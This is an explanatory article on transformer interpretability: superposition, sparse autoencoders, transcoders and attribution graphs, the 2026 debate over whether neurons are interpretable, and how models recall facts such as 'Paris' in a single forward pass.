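# Parallel feature activation in transformers and whether it explains fast answers to simple questions

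## What it would mean for parallel features to explain a fast answer

A large language model is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a text. Nearly all of today's models are transformers, a design from 2017 in which the text passes through a stack of layers. When a user types "What is the capital of France?", such a model usually gives a direct answer, which means it replies "Paris" straight away without writing any reasoning first. On a hard mathematics problem, the same model may write thousands of words of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it gives a result.

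One explanation of direct answers is that many features become active in parallel and support different candidate answers, and one candidate wins before the model writes a word. A feature is a direction in the model's activations (the numbers the network computes on its way to an output) that responds to a recognisable property or concept, such as France, capital cities, or the fact that the text is a question. Some of this explanation is certainly true of every transformer, even when it works on a hard question, so the explanation must be stated more precisely before any experiment can support or contradict it.

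### One question, one forward pass

The model first splits the question into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. In *One Size Does Not Fit All*, Kaplan (2026) gives figures for models small enough for personal devices: a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, 24 to 32 layers, and 1,536 numbers per token in a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training sets).

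From here on, each token position has a running vector called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compare it to a communication channel because it does no processing itself and only holds the sum of what the layers have added. The stream can hold more features than it has dimensions, though with some interference between them. Researchers call this superposition.

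Each layer has an attention part and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). The attention part consists of several heads, which move information from one position to another. For example, a head can move information from the position of the word "France" to the end of the question. The MLP works on each position separately and uses many neurons to compute something new from what the stream already holds. It might, for instance, add a component that favours "Paris".

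After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream at the final position by a fixed matrix, the unembedding, and gets one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. If we leave aside a rescaling step, the logit for "Paris" is a plain sum:

logit(Paris) = u · (token vector + all head outputs + all MLP outputs)

Here u is the row of the unembedding matrix for "Paris". The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The model outputs "Paris" after one forward pass.

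### What runs in parallel and what has to wait

Much of this happens at the same time. Each layer processes all the positions of the question together. Its heads run in parallel with one another, and so do the neurons in its MLP. The heads' independence is hard to see in the usual descriptions, which stack the heads' results and multiply the stack by one big matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that splitting this matrix into one block per head gives the same output. Each head multiplies its result by its own block and adds the product to the residual stream.

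Parallel pathways can also run through many layers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku names the sport that Michael Jordan plays. One route ran from features for Michael Jordan to "basketball". Another started from the word "sport" and made the model more likely to name sports in general. Both made "basketball" more likely, and neither depended on the other's result.

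Some computations in a transformer can't run in parallel because they need the result of an earlier one. Layer 15 needs the output of layer 14, and the second word of a reply needs the first. Each such computation is a serial step, and the architecture limits how many fit into a forward pass. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) calculates upper bounds on this number. It measures depth as the longest chain of elementary operations between input and output, where each operation combines at most two numbers. Adding four numbers has depth two, because the two pairs can be added at the same time and their sums added next. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the depth is at most 4,490 at 1 billion parameters and 11,662 at 27 billion. The bound for the larger model is given by 11,322 + 20 · log₂ T, where T is the length of the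 text in tokens, so doubling the length adds only 20. These figures count single arithmetic operations such as additions and multiplications, so a depth of 11,662 does not mean 11,662 steps of reasoning.

Within a forward pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. To get a late result back to the early layers, a standard transformer has to output a token and start another pass with that token in the input. A chain of thought does this repeatedly. Newer models have not overcome this limit by becoming much deeper. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) found in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* that the serial depth of open-weight models mostly follows their layer count and has grown slowly. They also quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the company's current frontier models are within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth.

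### Four meanings of "fast"

Calling "Paris" a fast answer can mean any of four things: the reply took little clock time, the model wrote no reasoning first, the computation inside the forward pass needed few serial steps, or "Paris" was already the leading candidate at an early layer and the later layers left it in place. All four may well be true for the France question, so they are easy to mistake for a single property.

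The time a transformer takes to answer has little to do with the difficulty of the question in itself. A standard transformer runs every layer for every token, so, in Kaplan's comparison, the word "the" in a stock phrase takes as much computation as the last digit of a calculation. *AgentTTS* (2025), a paper on how to allocate a computing budget, estimates the operations per token as 2M + 4LDt, where M is the number of parameters (without the embeddings), L the number of layers, D the width of the residual stream and t the number of tokens so far. For Kaplan's 1.5-billion-parameter model, which has 28 layers, the first term is roughly 3 billion and the second, ten tokens into a question, is under 2 million. The formula doesn't depend on the content of the question, so "What is the capital of France?" and "What is the fortieth prime number?" take nearly the same amount of computation per pass.

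The number of passes does vary. In *EdgeReasoning*, Kubwimana and Huang (2025) timed models on a small Nvidia computer with 150 questions from a general-knowledge test. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters took 2.5 seconds per question on average. A Llama model of the same size, further trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, took 143.3 seconds, although it produced slightly more tokens per second (7.8 against 6.6). It took longer because it wrote more, about 1,100 tokens per question against about 17 on these figures. Its accuracy was 61.7 per cent, against 58.3. Reading the question takes very little of the time, since the model processes the whole prompt in parallel. *Understanding Inference Scaling for LLMs* (2026) reports that in reasoning workloads, more than 99 per cent of the clock time goes into writing tokens one by one.

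Some systems do not use the same amount of computation for every token. They may let a model stop at an intermediate layer when the next token already looks certain. Kaplan tried this at half depth, and 96 per cent of the tokens in answers to arithmetic word problems qualified, against 8 per cent in Chinese-language explanations. However, three models that solved all sixty test problems at full depth solved only 10 to 28 of them with early exit. Stopping early also leaves gaps in the stored state needed for later tokens. *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (2026) gives this as one reason the method is hard to run efficiently on standard transformers. Looped models, which send the text through the same block of layers several times, are a clearer exception. *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs* (2026) describes a family of them, Ouro, with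 a learned gate that can end the loop sooner on easy tokens. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them in a single pass, which speeds up predictable text.

In an ordinary transformer, the wait is short mostly because the model writes little. The other two meanings of "fast", that the answer appears in an early layer or takes few serial steps, don't affect the wait. If "Paris" leads by layer 10 of 28, the remaining 18 layers still run. An answer that needs only a step or two may also appear in a late layer, because the layers that perform those steps are near the top. Parallel features are supposed to explain why the model can answer without written reasoning, and they would most plausibly do so by keeping the number of serial steps small.

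### What "compete" means at a minimum

Suppose that only three tokens are possible, with invented logits of 2 for "Paris", 1 for "Lyon" and 0 for "Marseille". The powers of e are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probability of "Paris" is 7.39 / 11.11, or 66.5 per cent. Now suppose that one more head adds 2 to the logit for "Paris" without changing the others, and then another head does the same.

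| Candidate | Starting logit | Probability at the start | After +2 for "Paris" | After a further +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 2 | 66.5% | 93.6% | 99.1% |
| Lyon | 1 | 24.5% | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| Marseille | 0 | 9.0% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

"Lyon" loses about four fifths of its probability at the first step, though its logit never changes. This is competition in the weakest sense, and any model that ends in a softmax has it, however simple the rest of the model is.

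The two heads made identical contributions, but the first raised the probability by 27 percentage points and the second by between 5 and 6. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by one point or by forty, depending on where it started. They prefer to measure the difference between two logits, which here goes from 1 to 3 to 5. A contribution that raised all three candidates equally would leave that difference, and the whole table, unchanged. The general push towards naming a sport in the Michael Jordan example presumably has a somewhat similar effect, since it favours "basketball" over words that are not sports but does much less to separate it from "tennis".

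In a stronger kind of competition, one component works against another, either by lowering a rival answer's logit or by weakening the features that support it. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) gives a small example that separates the two kinds. Given text saying that a princess lost something, a model predicts "her" as the next word. One pathway carries the femaleness of "princess" forward through an attention layer, and another detects the verb "lost" in an MLP layer and makes an object pronoun more likely. Six small pieces of the network, all in these two pathways, are enough to give "her" a high probability, but not to suppress the other pathways, which would predict different words. Evidence that several pathways support an answer therefore doesn't show that any component suppresses its rivals.

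### A test for the explanation

Features are active in parallel in every forward pass, including each pass that writes a token of a chain of thought. Each 1,100-token reply in Kubwimana and Huang's timings therefore involved about 1,100 passes with features active in parallel. Lindsey and colleagues, who draw attribution graphs (maps of which features influenced which others on a single prompt), call parallel mechanisms "the rule, not the exception". They also say that their graphs give satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, so this claim is based on a selected sample. If the claim holds, it weakens the simple version of the explanation, because parallel features that are present for every token cannot by themselves explain why some questions get a direct answer and others get a page of working.

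An adequate explanation has to show that parallel pathways produce the answer, that removing them changes it, and that harder questions need something such pathways cannot supply in a single pass.

The comparison with harder questions is easy to get wrong, because questions are hard for different reasons. The name of a minor medieval bishop is hard because few texts mention him, and more serial steps may not help. Serial computation is more clearly needed to find the fortieth prime number, which anyone who has not memorised it must work out by following a procedure. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point to results in complexity theory showing that, if some widely believed conjectures are true, a computer can solve some problems in reasonable time that no shallow circuit can, including certain planning problems. This is a good reason to expect a limit somewhere, but finding it for a particular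 model on questions of ordinary size takes experiments.

The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, as if the model ended there, and lists the highest-scoring tokens. If "Paris" tops the list at layer 20, the answer was available in readable form by that layer. If "Paris" is not at the top, the answer may still be present in a form the lens can't read. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, explains that the lens assumes all layers use the same coordinates. This assumption is reasonable near the end of the network but much less so near the beginning, so nonsense tokens at layer 5 may be a fault of the lens.

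In ablation, an experimenter deletes an activation, usually by setting it to zero or to its average value, and measures how the output changes. Activation patching replaces the activation with one from a different prompt. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in", saves its activations, and inserts some of them into a run on "The Colosseum is in". If "Paris" becomes more likely relative to "Rome", the inserted activations carried information about the landmark. Both prompts are English sentences about a location, so patching leaves the processing of those shared properties intact, whereas ablation might damage it.

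Removing one pathway at a time can mislead when pathways are parallel. Suppose that either of two pathways is enough to produce "Paris". Removing either one alone leaves the answer unchanged, so neither seems to matter. Heimersheim and Nanda compare this to an OR gate in a circuit and recommend the reverse experiment, which starts from a run on a different prompt, without the right answer, and restores one pathway at a time. The problem is worse in real models because they have backup heads, which do little until an experimenter disables another head. In one measurement that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup compensated for about 70 per cent of the loss. If removing a single pathway changes nothing, that is therefore weak evidence against the parallel account, and a fair test has to remove the candidate pathways together.

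## How many features can be active at once, and how they are read (2021 to 2026)

Before an experimenter can remove several pathways together, someone has to find them. At the end of "What is the capital of France?", the residual stream of Kaplan's small model is a list of 1,536 numbers, and none of them stands for France by itself. Most attempts to make sense of such lists start from a hypothesis that Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, set out in detail. They treat an activation as a weighted sum of feature directions:

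activation = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …

Here W₁ is the direction for feature 1, and x₁ is how strongly that feature is active. Nearly all the strengths are zero on any one text, because few texts concern France, Hebrew grammar and tax law at once. Researchers call this sparsity. A feature may depend on the text in a complicated way, but features combine by addition, so a later layer can detect "France" without first identifying the other features in the sum.

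Some concepts don't fit a single straight direction. Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks, gives the example of a model that represents the position of a car on a hill. Moving the activation in a straight line from one position to another garbles the model's output at some points along the way, and sometimes makes the car jump to a different place. For the names of countries and cities, straight directions work well enough that most of the research relies on them.

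### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case of superposition has two features and one dimension. Feature 1 points in the positive direction and feature 2 in the negative direction, so the stored number is h = x₁ − x₂. The network reads feature 1 by applying a ReLU to h, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. It reads feature 2 by flipping the sign of h and then applying the ReLU.

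| True x₁ | True x₂ | Stored number h | Reading of x₁ | Reading of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

The readings are exact when only one feature is active. When both are active, the features nearly cancel and both readings are wrong. Without the ReLU, even the first row would be wrong, because the reading of x₂ would be −0.8.

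Whether sharing a dimension reduces error depends on how often the two features are active together. Suppose each is active on a share p of inputs, independently of the other, with a strength distributed uniformly between 0 and 1. The average squared error from sharing is then p²/3. Giving the whole dimension to feature 1 and always guessing the average for feature 2 produces an error of p/3 − p²/4. If both features are always active (p = 1), the error from sharing is four times as large, at 0.33 against 0.08. If each is active on one input in twenty, the error from sharing is about nineteen times smaller, at 0.0008 against 0.016. The two errors are equal at p = 4/7.

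Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks can learn such arrangements through training. In one experiment, the network had to compress 20 features into 5 dimensions and then reconstruct them, with each feature counting 0.7 times as much as the one before. When the features were active all the time, the network kept the five most important and dropped the rest. The less often the features were active, the more of them the network stored, at first in opposite pairs like the one above and later in more elaborate shapes. A version without the ReLU never stored the extra features. The result is unusually clear because the researchers generated the data and so knew the true features, which nobody knows for a language model. They say it is very unclear how much carries over to real networks.

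### How many at a time

With more dimensions, the features no longer need to be exact opposites. A stream of 1,536 numbers can hold only 1,536 directions that are all at right angles to one another, but far more that are nearly at right angles. Two random directions in it typically overlap by about 0.026, on a scale where 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction.

These small overlaps add up when many features are active together. Suppose a million features have random directions, each active one has a strength of 1, and a feature counts as "on" when its reading is above 0.5. An inactive feature should read 0, but each active feature shifts its reading slightly. With k features active, the typical size of this combined interference is √(k/1536).

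| Features active together | Typical interference | Inactive features wrongly read as "on", out of a million |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.08 | fewer than 1 |
| 20 | 0.11 | about 6 |
| 50 | 0.18 | about 2,800 |
| 100 | 0.26 | about 25,000 |

The stream can therefore store a million features but use only a couple of dozen at a time before the readings become unreliable. Trained networks can do better, because they can put features that often occur together at right angles to each other, and because many misreadings may do no harm. Even so, the number of features active at once is limited much more than the number stored.

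### Computing with features that share neurons

To answer a question, a model must compute with features as well as store them. The France question needs something like a logical AND, so that "the text asks for a capital" and "the country is France" together favour "Paris", but neither does so alone. Elhage and colleagues showed that a small network can compute absolute values on features in superposition. Theorists then studied a more general task, in which a single MLP layer must compute the AND of every pair of m yes-or-no inputs when only a few inputs are on at once.

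The obvious design gives each pair its own neuron, which adds the two inputs, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU. The result is 1 if both inputs are on and 0 otherwise. A thousand inputs form 499,500 pairs, so this design requires that many neurons.

A much more efficient design uses 10,000 neurons and connects each to a random tenth of the inputs. Each neuron sums the inputs it receives, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU. Any two inputs, such as "capital" and "France", share about 100 neurons, and the average output of those neurons is used to judge whether both inputs are on. If both are on, each of the 100 neurons receives at least 2 and outputs at least 1, so the average is at least 1. If "France" is on, "capital" is off and two unrelated inputs are on, each of the 100 neurons receives 1 from "France" and has a one-in-ten chance of being connected to each unrelated input, so the average is about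 0.2. A threshold between 0.2 and 1 separates the two cases.

The saving grows with the number of inputs, m, because the number of neurons needed rises only as a power of the logarithm of m. A million inputs form about 500 billion pairs, yet doubling the layer to roughly 20,000 neurons keeps the errors about as small. The known construction needs more neurons when the inputs are themselves in superposition, because a neuron with many connections also collects the interference from its inputs. The number of neurons then grows roughly with the square root of m.

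This is the strongest theoretical reason to think that one forward pass could check a very large number of combinations in parallel. But very few of the checks come out positive. With three inputs on, for example, only three of the 499,500 ANDs are true.

The researchers proved the theorem by choosing suitable weights by hand. This shows that such weights exist, but not that training finds them, and the researchers expect real networks to do something messier. The theorem also assumes that few inputs are on at once and describes what happens as m becomes very large, so constant factors could make the design useless at the size of a real layer.

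Stacking such layers is also difficult. Because the weights are fixed after training, interference makes the same combinations of features go wrong in the same direction every time, rather than adding fresh noise on each input. ANDs that share an input also tend to overlap in the output, which makes them harder for another layer of this kind to use. The theory therefore supports many parallel checks in one layer better than a long chain of them.

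In a small experiment, theorists froze a layer with random weights and trained only the final readout. The errors were about as small as when they trained the whole layer. Being able to read "capital AND France" from a layer therefore doesn't show that the model learned to compute it there.

### Sparse autoencoders and what they find in random networks

If features share neurons, looking at neurons one by one could be hopeless, and researchers built tools to pull the features apart. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that they train on the activations of a large one. It turns an activation x into a long list of feature strengths f and then rebuilds the activation from the list:

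f = ReLU(E·x + b)

rebuilt x = D·f + c

Training adjusts the matrices E and D and the offsets b and c to minimise the squared difference between x and the rebuilt x, plus a penalty on the sum of the strengths. The penalty makes most entries of f zero for any given token. Each column of D is the direction of one feature. To label a feature, researchers collect the texts on which it is most active and look for what those texts have in common.

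Anthropic's researchers trained three such autoencoders on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and together they accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variation in the activations. This is a rough estimate of how many features are active at once, and it depends partly on the settings. A heavier penalty yields fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. The unexplained variation may also contain features the autoencoder missed.

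A more serious doubt comes from sparse autoencoders trained on transformers whose weights were still random. An automatic procedure scored the resulting features about as interpretable as those from trained models. One likely reason is that text is already sparse, since a given word is absent from most sentences. A random network preserves much of this sparsity, so an autoencoder can recover features for words and topics that the network has done nothing with. A random network may also create some sparse structure of its own. A feature label such as "France" is therefore poor evidence of a learned mechanism unless changing the feature also changes the answer.

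### From transcoders to attribution graphs

An autoencoder shows which features are present at one point in the network, but explaining a fast answer also requires showing how one feature leads to another. Transcoders, a variation on the autoencoder, were meant for this. A transcoder learns to predict an MLP's output from its input, again through a long list of features that are mostly zero. It therefore approximates the MLP's computation, whereas an autoencoder only reconstructs a state. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Lindsey and colleagues used one with 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

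Replacing all the MLPs with the transcoder gives what Anthropic's researchers call a replacement model. In their tests on a smaller model, its most likely next token matched the original's in only about half of cases.

To study a single prompt, they make the replacement model's output exactly match the original model's for that prompt. They run the original model, record its attention patterns and rescaling factors, and hold both fixed in the replacement model. Then they add back the difference between each MLP's true output and the transcoder's prediction, as a correction called an error node.

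Holding so much fixed also makes it simple to calculate how much one feature influences another. Suppose a "France" feature has a strength of 3, and each unit of strength adds 0.4 to the input of a "say Paris" feature. The link between them then has a weight of 1.2. If a "capital" feature adds 0.6 and an error node adds 0.2, the total input is 2.0, and "France" supplied 60 per cent of it. The attribution graph consists of all these links, from the tokens of the prompt through the features and error nodes to the logits.

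The full graph for even a short question is too big to read, so a pruning program keeps only the nodes and links that carry most of the influence on the output. The researchers then group the remaining features by hand. For example, they might put together several features that respond to France in slightly different contexts.

The graph is only a hypothesis about the original model, so researchers test it by intervening on that model. They might suppress the whole "France" group and check whether "say Paris" weakens and the logit for "Paris" falls, as the graph predicts. They could also add the features for another country and see whether the model answers with that country's capital instead. These interventions provide most of the evidence, since they don't depend on the replacement model being a good copy of the original.

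### Where the graphs fall short

Lindsey and colleagues report a success rate of about a quarter, which has several causes. Because the method takes the attention patterns as given, a graph can show that information moved from "France" to the end of the question but not why the attention head attended to "France". On prompts where the main difficulty is selecting the right word to attend to, the graph leaves out most of what a reader would want to know. Error nodes also have a measurable influence on the answer, but nobody knows what they represent, so the graph may miss an important pathway that runs through them.

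The transcoder may also compute the right output differently from the original model. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* attributes this problem to the transcoder being a different kind of function from the MLPs it replaces. That difference makes it hard to relate the transcoder's features to the original model's weights, or to know whether an explanation based on those features still holds on other kinds of text.

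A graph built with a cross-layer transcoder may hide some of the serial steps behind a fast answer. A cross-layer transcoder is trained to use few features, and a feature at layer 5 can write directly into layer 20. If the original model took several small steps between those layers, the graph may show a single link. Two short parallel routes in the graph could therefore stand for longer serial routes in the model. Interventions on the original model can confirm that both routes matter, but they provide less evidence about how many steps each one takes.

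*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* instead splits the weights themselves into many simple pieces. The pieces are trained to add up to the original weights, with only a few necessary on any given text. To check that the others are unnecessary, the method deletes them in the combinations that do the most damage. It can also handle attention, including computations that several heads share, which transcoders for MLPs leave out. So far the method has been shown only on a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, so it can't yet replace attribution graphs for models like Claude.

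### The dispute over neurons

All these tools rest on the assumption that single neurons are poor units for explaining a model. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues challenged this assumption in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, which reported that explanations using plain MLP neurons can be as sparse as those using autoencoder features. About a hundred neurons were enough to control whether a model made its verbs agree with their subjects.

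Nick Cammarata went much further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay Goodfire published on 15 October 2026. He had helped make the case for superposition, and he now argues that the field, including himself, misread the evidence.

Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network. One of its neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and researchers took it as the standard example of a neuron with unrelated meanings. Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that it also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, and that rounded shapes have the opposite effect. In another well-known case, a car feature seemed to be spread over several dog neurons, apparently stored there for later layers to read. According to Cammarata, no later neuron reads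 that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

He also trained versions of InceptionV1 with a modernised architecture. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 per cent were in the modernised network of the same size, trained on the same data. He repeated this over a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader concepts, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car. Superposition would predict that they combine unrelated concepts, which they didn't.

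He thinks most of the remaining mixtures are cases of "recursive generalization", in which a neuron learns to detect additional, related features during training. One language-model neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The basic toy experiments on superposition were unlikely to reveal this because their artificial features were independent of one another, so a neuron had no related features to learn.

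Cammarata did a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model. He counted each neuron's strongly positive and strongly negative activations separately, calling each set a pole. Roughly 90 per cent of poles had one main function, about 7 per cent had two related functions, and about 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. He warns that these shares depend on what counts as one function and on whether weak activations are included. For instance, a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. In small samples that he examined more closely, considering only strong activations, about 97 per cent of poles were not arbitrary mixtures.

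Cammarata's earlier project at OpenAI, in 2023, found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable. Zvi Mowshowitz points out on his blog, thezvi, that the 1.7 and 90 per cent figures aren't directly comparable. The earlier one came from GPT-2 XL, a much older model. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a fairer comparison. Cammarata now puts the share of GPT-2 XL neurons with one main meaning at about 70 per cent, in a random sample of 500. Since the model is the same, most of the rise from 1.7 to 70 per cent must come from better tools or a more generous standard, but we can't tell from these figures how much each contributed.

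Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, considers the definition of a neuron with a single meaning too loose and thinks several of the examples still have more than one, IBTimes UK reports. He called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to Hindustan Times, he also worries that understanding some of what a neuron does won't guarantee a complete picture, because the neuron may play a different part when it fires together with another. This is a problem for reading a model's plans from a list of neuron labels, but a smaller one for a question about Paris, where an experimenter can test the combination directly.

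Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tries to answer the criticism that the labels are loose by measuring the model's predictions. The team studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token. On each forward pass they deleted the weakest 92.2 per cent of the neuron activations in those parts, and the model's prediction error rose by 2.9 per cent. So weak activations, which the labels fit worst, matter little on average, although an average over ordinary text can hide serious damage on rare or difficult tasks.

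They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. From the description alone, another model could tell passages on which the neuron fired from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This test is easy, since even a description as vague as "geography" might do well. In a harder test, they deleted a neuron and put back activations that a model had simulated from the description. This repaired 73 per cent of the damage that such a replacement could repair. Tigges and colleagues still say that some neurons have several unrelated meanings. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the LessWrong user testingthewaters adds that the results depend entirely on the texts in the test, and asks for results on nonsense, on attempts to trick the model, and on patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt.

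Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, study what neurons output. Whenever a neuron fires, it adds a positive or negative multiple of the same vector to the residual stream. If that vector stood for two unrelated concepts, both would enter the stream together. They looked for such cases with the J-lens, which lists the words an activation makes a model more likely to say, and found them in about 1 per cent of their samples or fewer.

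One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. It seems to mix unrelated things if we look only at the texts that activate it, but in both cases it pushes the output toward "John". A method based on output words may miss concepts that have no word, so the true share of double meanings could be higher.

### What remains if the neurons are clean

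If Cammarata is right, many units still act in parallel in each forward pass and add their contributions to a shared stream. Describing the model in neurons instead of learned features doesn't change the sum that produces the logit for "Paris". Past interventions on original models also still count as evidence, because researchers measured a change in the real output, whatever they called the thing they changed.

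Superposition would also remain in the residual stream. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 MLP neurons that all write into a 1,600-dimensional stream, or 192 neurons per dimension. Even if each neuron had exactly one meaning, their output directions could not all be at right angles, so there would still be some interference between them.

If each neuron has one job, computation in superposition would lose support, at least as a description of what trained MLPs do. A layer of 10,000 neurons would perform something like 10,000 checks at once, not half a million, which is still ample for a question about a capital city. Circuit graphs would also be simpler. Arora and colleagues already trace circuits directly through the neurons, without a transcoder that might compute its output differently from the model.

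Even if neurons were clean, each fact would not necessarily have its own neuron. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

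## How models recall a simple fact (2021 to 2024)

If no single neuron holds a fact, many neurons have to contribute to the answer. Most research on how they do so starts from a description of the MLP by Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. Leaving out a constant, they write the output of an MLP layer as

MLP(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + m₃v₃ + …, where mᵢ = ReLU(x · kᵢ)

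Here x is the vector at one token position. Each neuron has a key kᵢ (its input weights) and a value vᵢ (its output weights). The better x matches the key, the more of the value the neuron adds to the residual stream. Geva and colleagues call each key-value pair a memory.

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2021) examined a 16-layer model with 247 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 memories in each layer. Graduate students read the 25 passages that most activated each of 160 sampled memories, and found at least one recurring pattern for each memory. Memories in the lower layers mostly responded to wording, such as text ending in "substitutes", while those in the upper layers responded more to topics, such as television shows. Later work also describes these layers as memories, including *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable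 as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

On a typical text, between 10 and 50 per cent of the memories in a layer were active, or roughly 400 to 2,000 of them. In at least 68 per cent of cases, the layer's top token was different from the top token of every individual memory. This is early evidence that many parallel contributions can combine to produce a result that none of them would produce alone. However, the evidence comes from ordinary Wikipedia sentences, not factual questions.

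### Looking up the subject

In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Neel Nanda explains factual recall using the example of Michael Jordan. Given "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model combines "this token is Jordan" with "the previous token is Michael". The MLPs at the "Jordan" position use this combination to look up and add stored facts about him, including basketball and Chicago. The model looks up many facts at once because each position receives information only from earlier ones, and the words that determine which fact is needed, "plays the sport of", come after "Jordan". *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) presents the same example with a single Michael Jordan feature whose outgoing weights hold the facts, and calls this an idealised case.

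The evidence for such a lookup comes largely from *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* by Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023). They studied GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion), using about 1,200 prompts per model that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by". They concluded that recall has three stages.

In the first, called subject enrichment, the model adds many attributes to the last token of the subject. The researchers used the logit lens to find the 50 highest-scoring tokens at that position. For the quarterback Joe Montana, GPT-J's list included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". The share of the 50 that also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject rose through the layers to nearly half. When the researchers averaged the subject's initial token vectors, the share was about 4 per cent in GPT-2 and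 12 per cent in GPT-J. Deleting the outputs of ten consecutive early MLP layers at this position reduced GPT-2's share by about 88 per cent, while deleting attention outputs reduced it by less than 30 per cent.

Next, information about the relation ("is owned by") reaches the last position of the prompt. Attention heads then extract the right attribute from the enriched subject. Geva and colleagues found this order by stopping the last position from attending to certain words, a few layers at a time. Blocking the words outside the subject reduced the probability of the right answer by 35 to 45 per cent, and blocking the subject reduced it by up to 60 per cent. The effect of blocking the subject appeared in later layers, whether the subject came before or after the other words.

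For 68.2 per cent of the prompts given to GPT-2, the attention output of at least one layer ranked the model's eventual answer first among all tokens. The MLPs at the last position did this for 31.3 per cent. When attention ranked the answer first, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's own representation, so the heads did more than copy the top-ranked token from that representation.

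Nanda's explanation of why models look everything up depends on word order. In "What is the capital of France?", "capital" comes before "France", so the lookup at "France" could favour capitals from the start. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) studied a similar case in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*. The correct ending for "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" is "Real Madrid", but with 2020 it is "Juventus". They ran such prompts with two different years and copied the activation at the last token of the name from the first year's run into the second's. This raised the logit of the first year's answer, lowered that of the second year's, and hardly changed those for other years. The lookup had therefore already taken the year into account.

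### Adding up partial answers

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, argue that models recall facts mainly by addition. Several different components each raise the logit of the right answer. Many of them would produce a wrong answer on their own, but the right answer has the highest total because all of them add to it.

They illustrate this with a test for whether a number is divisible by 6. One circuit adds 1 if the number is divisible by 2, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and a constant subtracts 1.5. The total is 0.5 for 6, −0.5 for 4 or 9, and −1.5 for 5. Only multiples of 6 have a positive total, although neither circuit can identify them alone and each works without the other's result.

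Their main experiments used Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, and 106 prompts covering ten relations. Because the logits are a sum, they could calculate how much each attention head added to every token's logit. They then split that amount by the words the head took its information from.

Attention heads called subject heads take at least ten times as much from the subject as from the relation. One such head boosts "basketball" for Michael Jordan, and another boosts "USA". They can do this whatever relation the prompt contains, so "basketball" gets a boost even after "Michael Jordan is from the country of".

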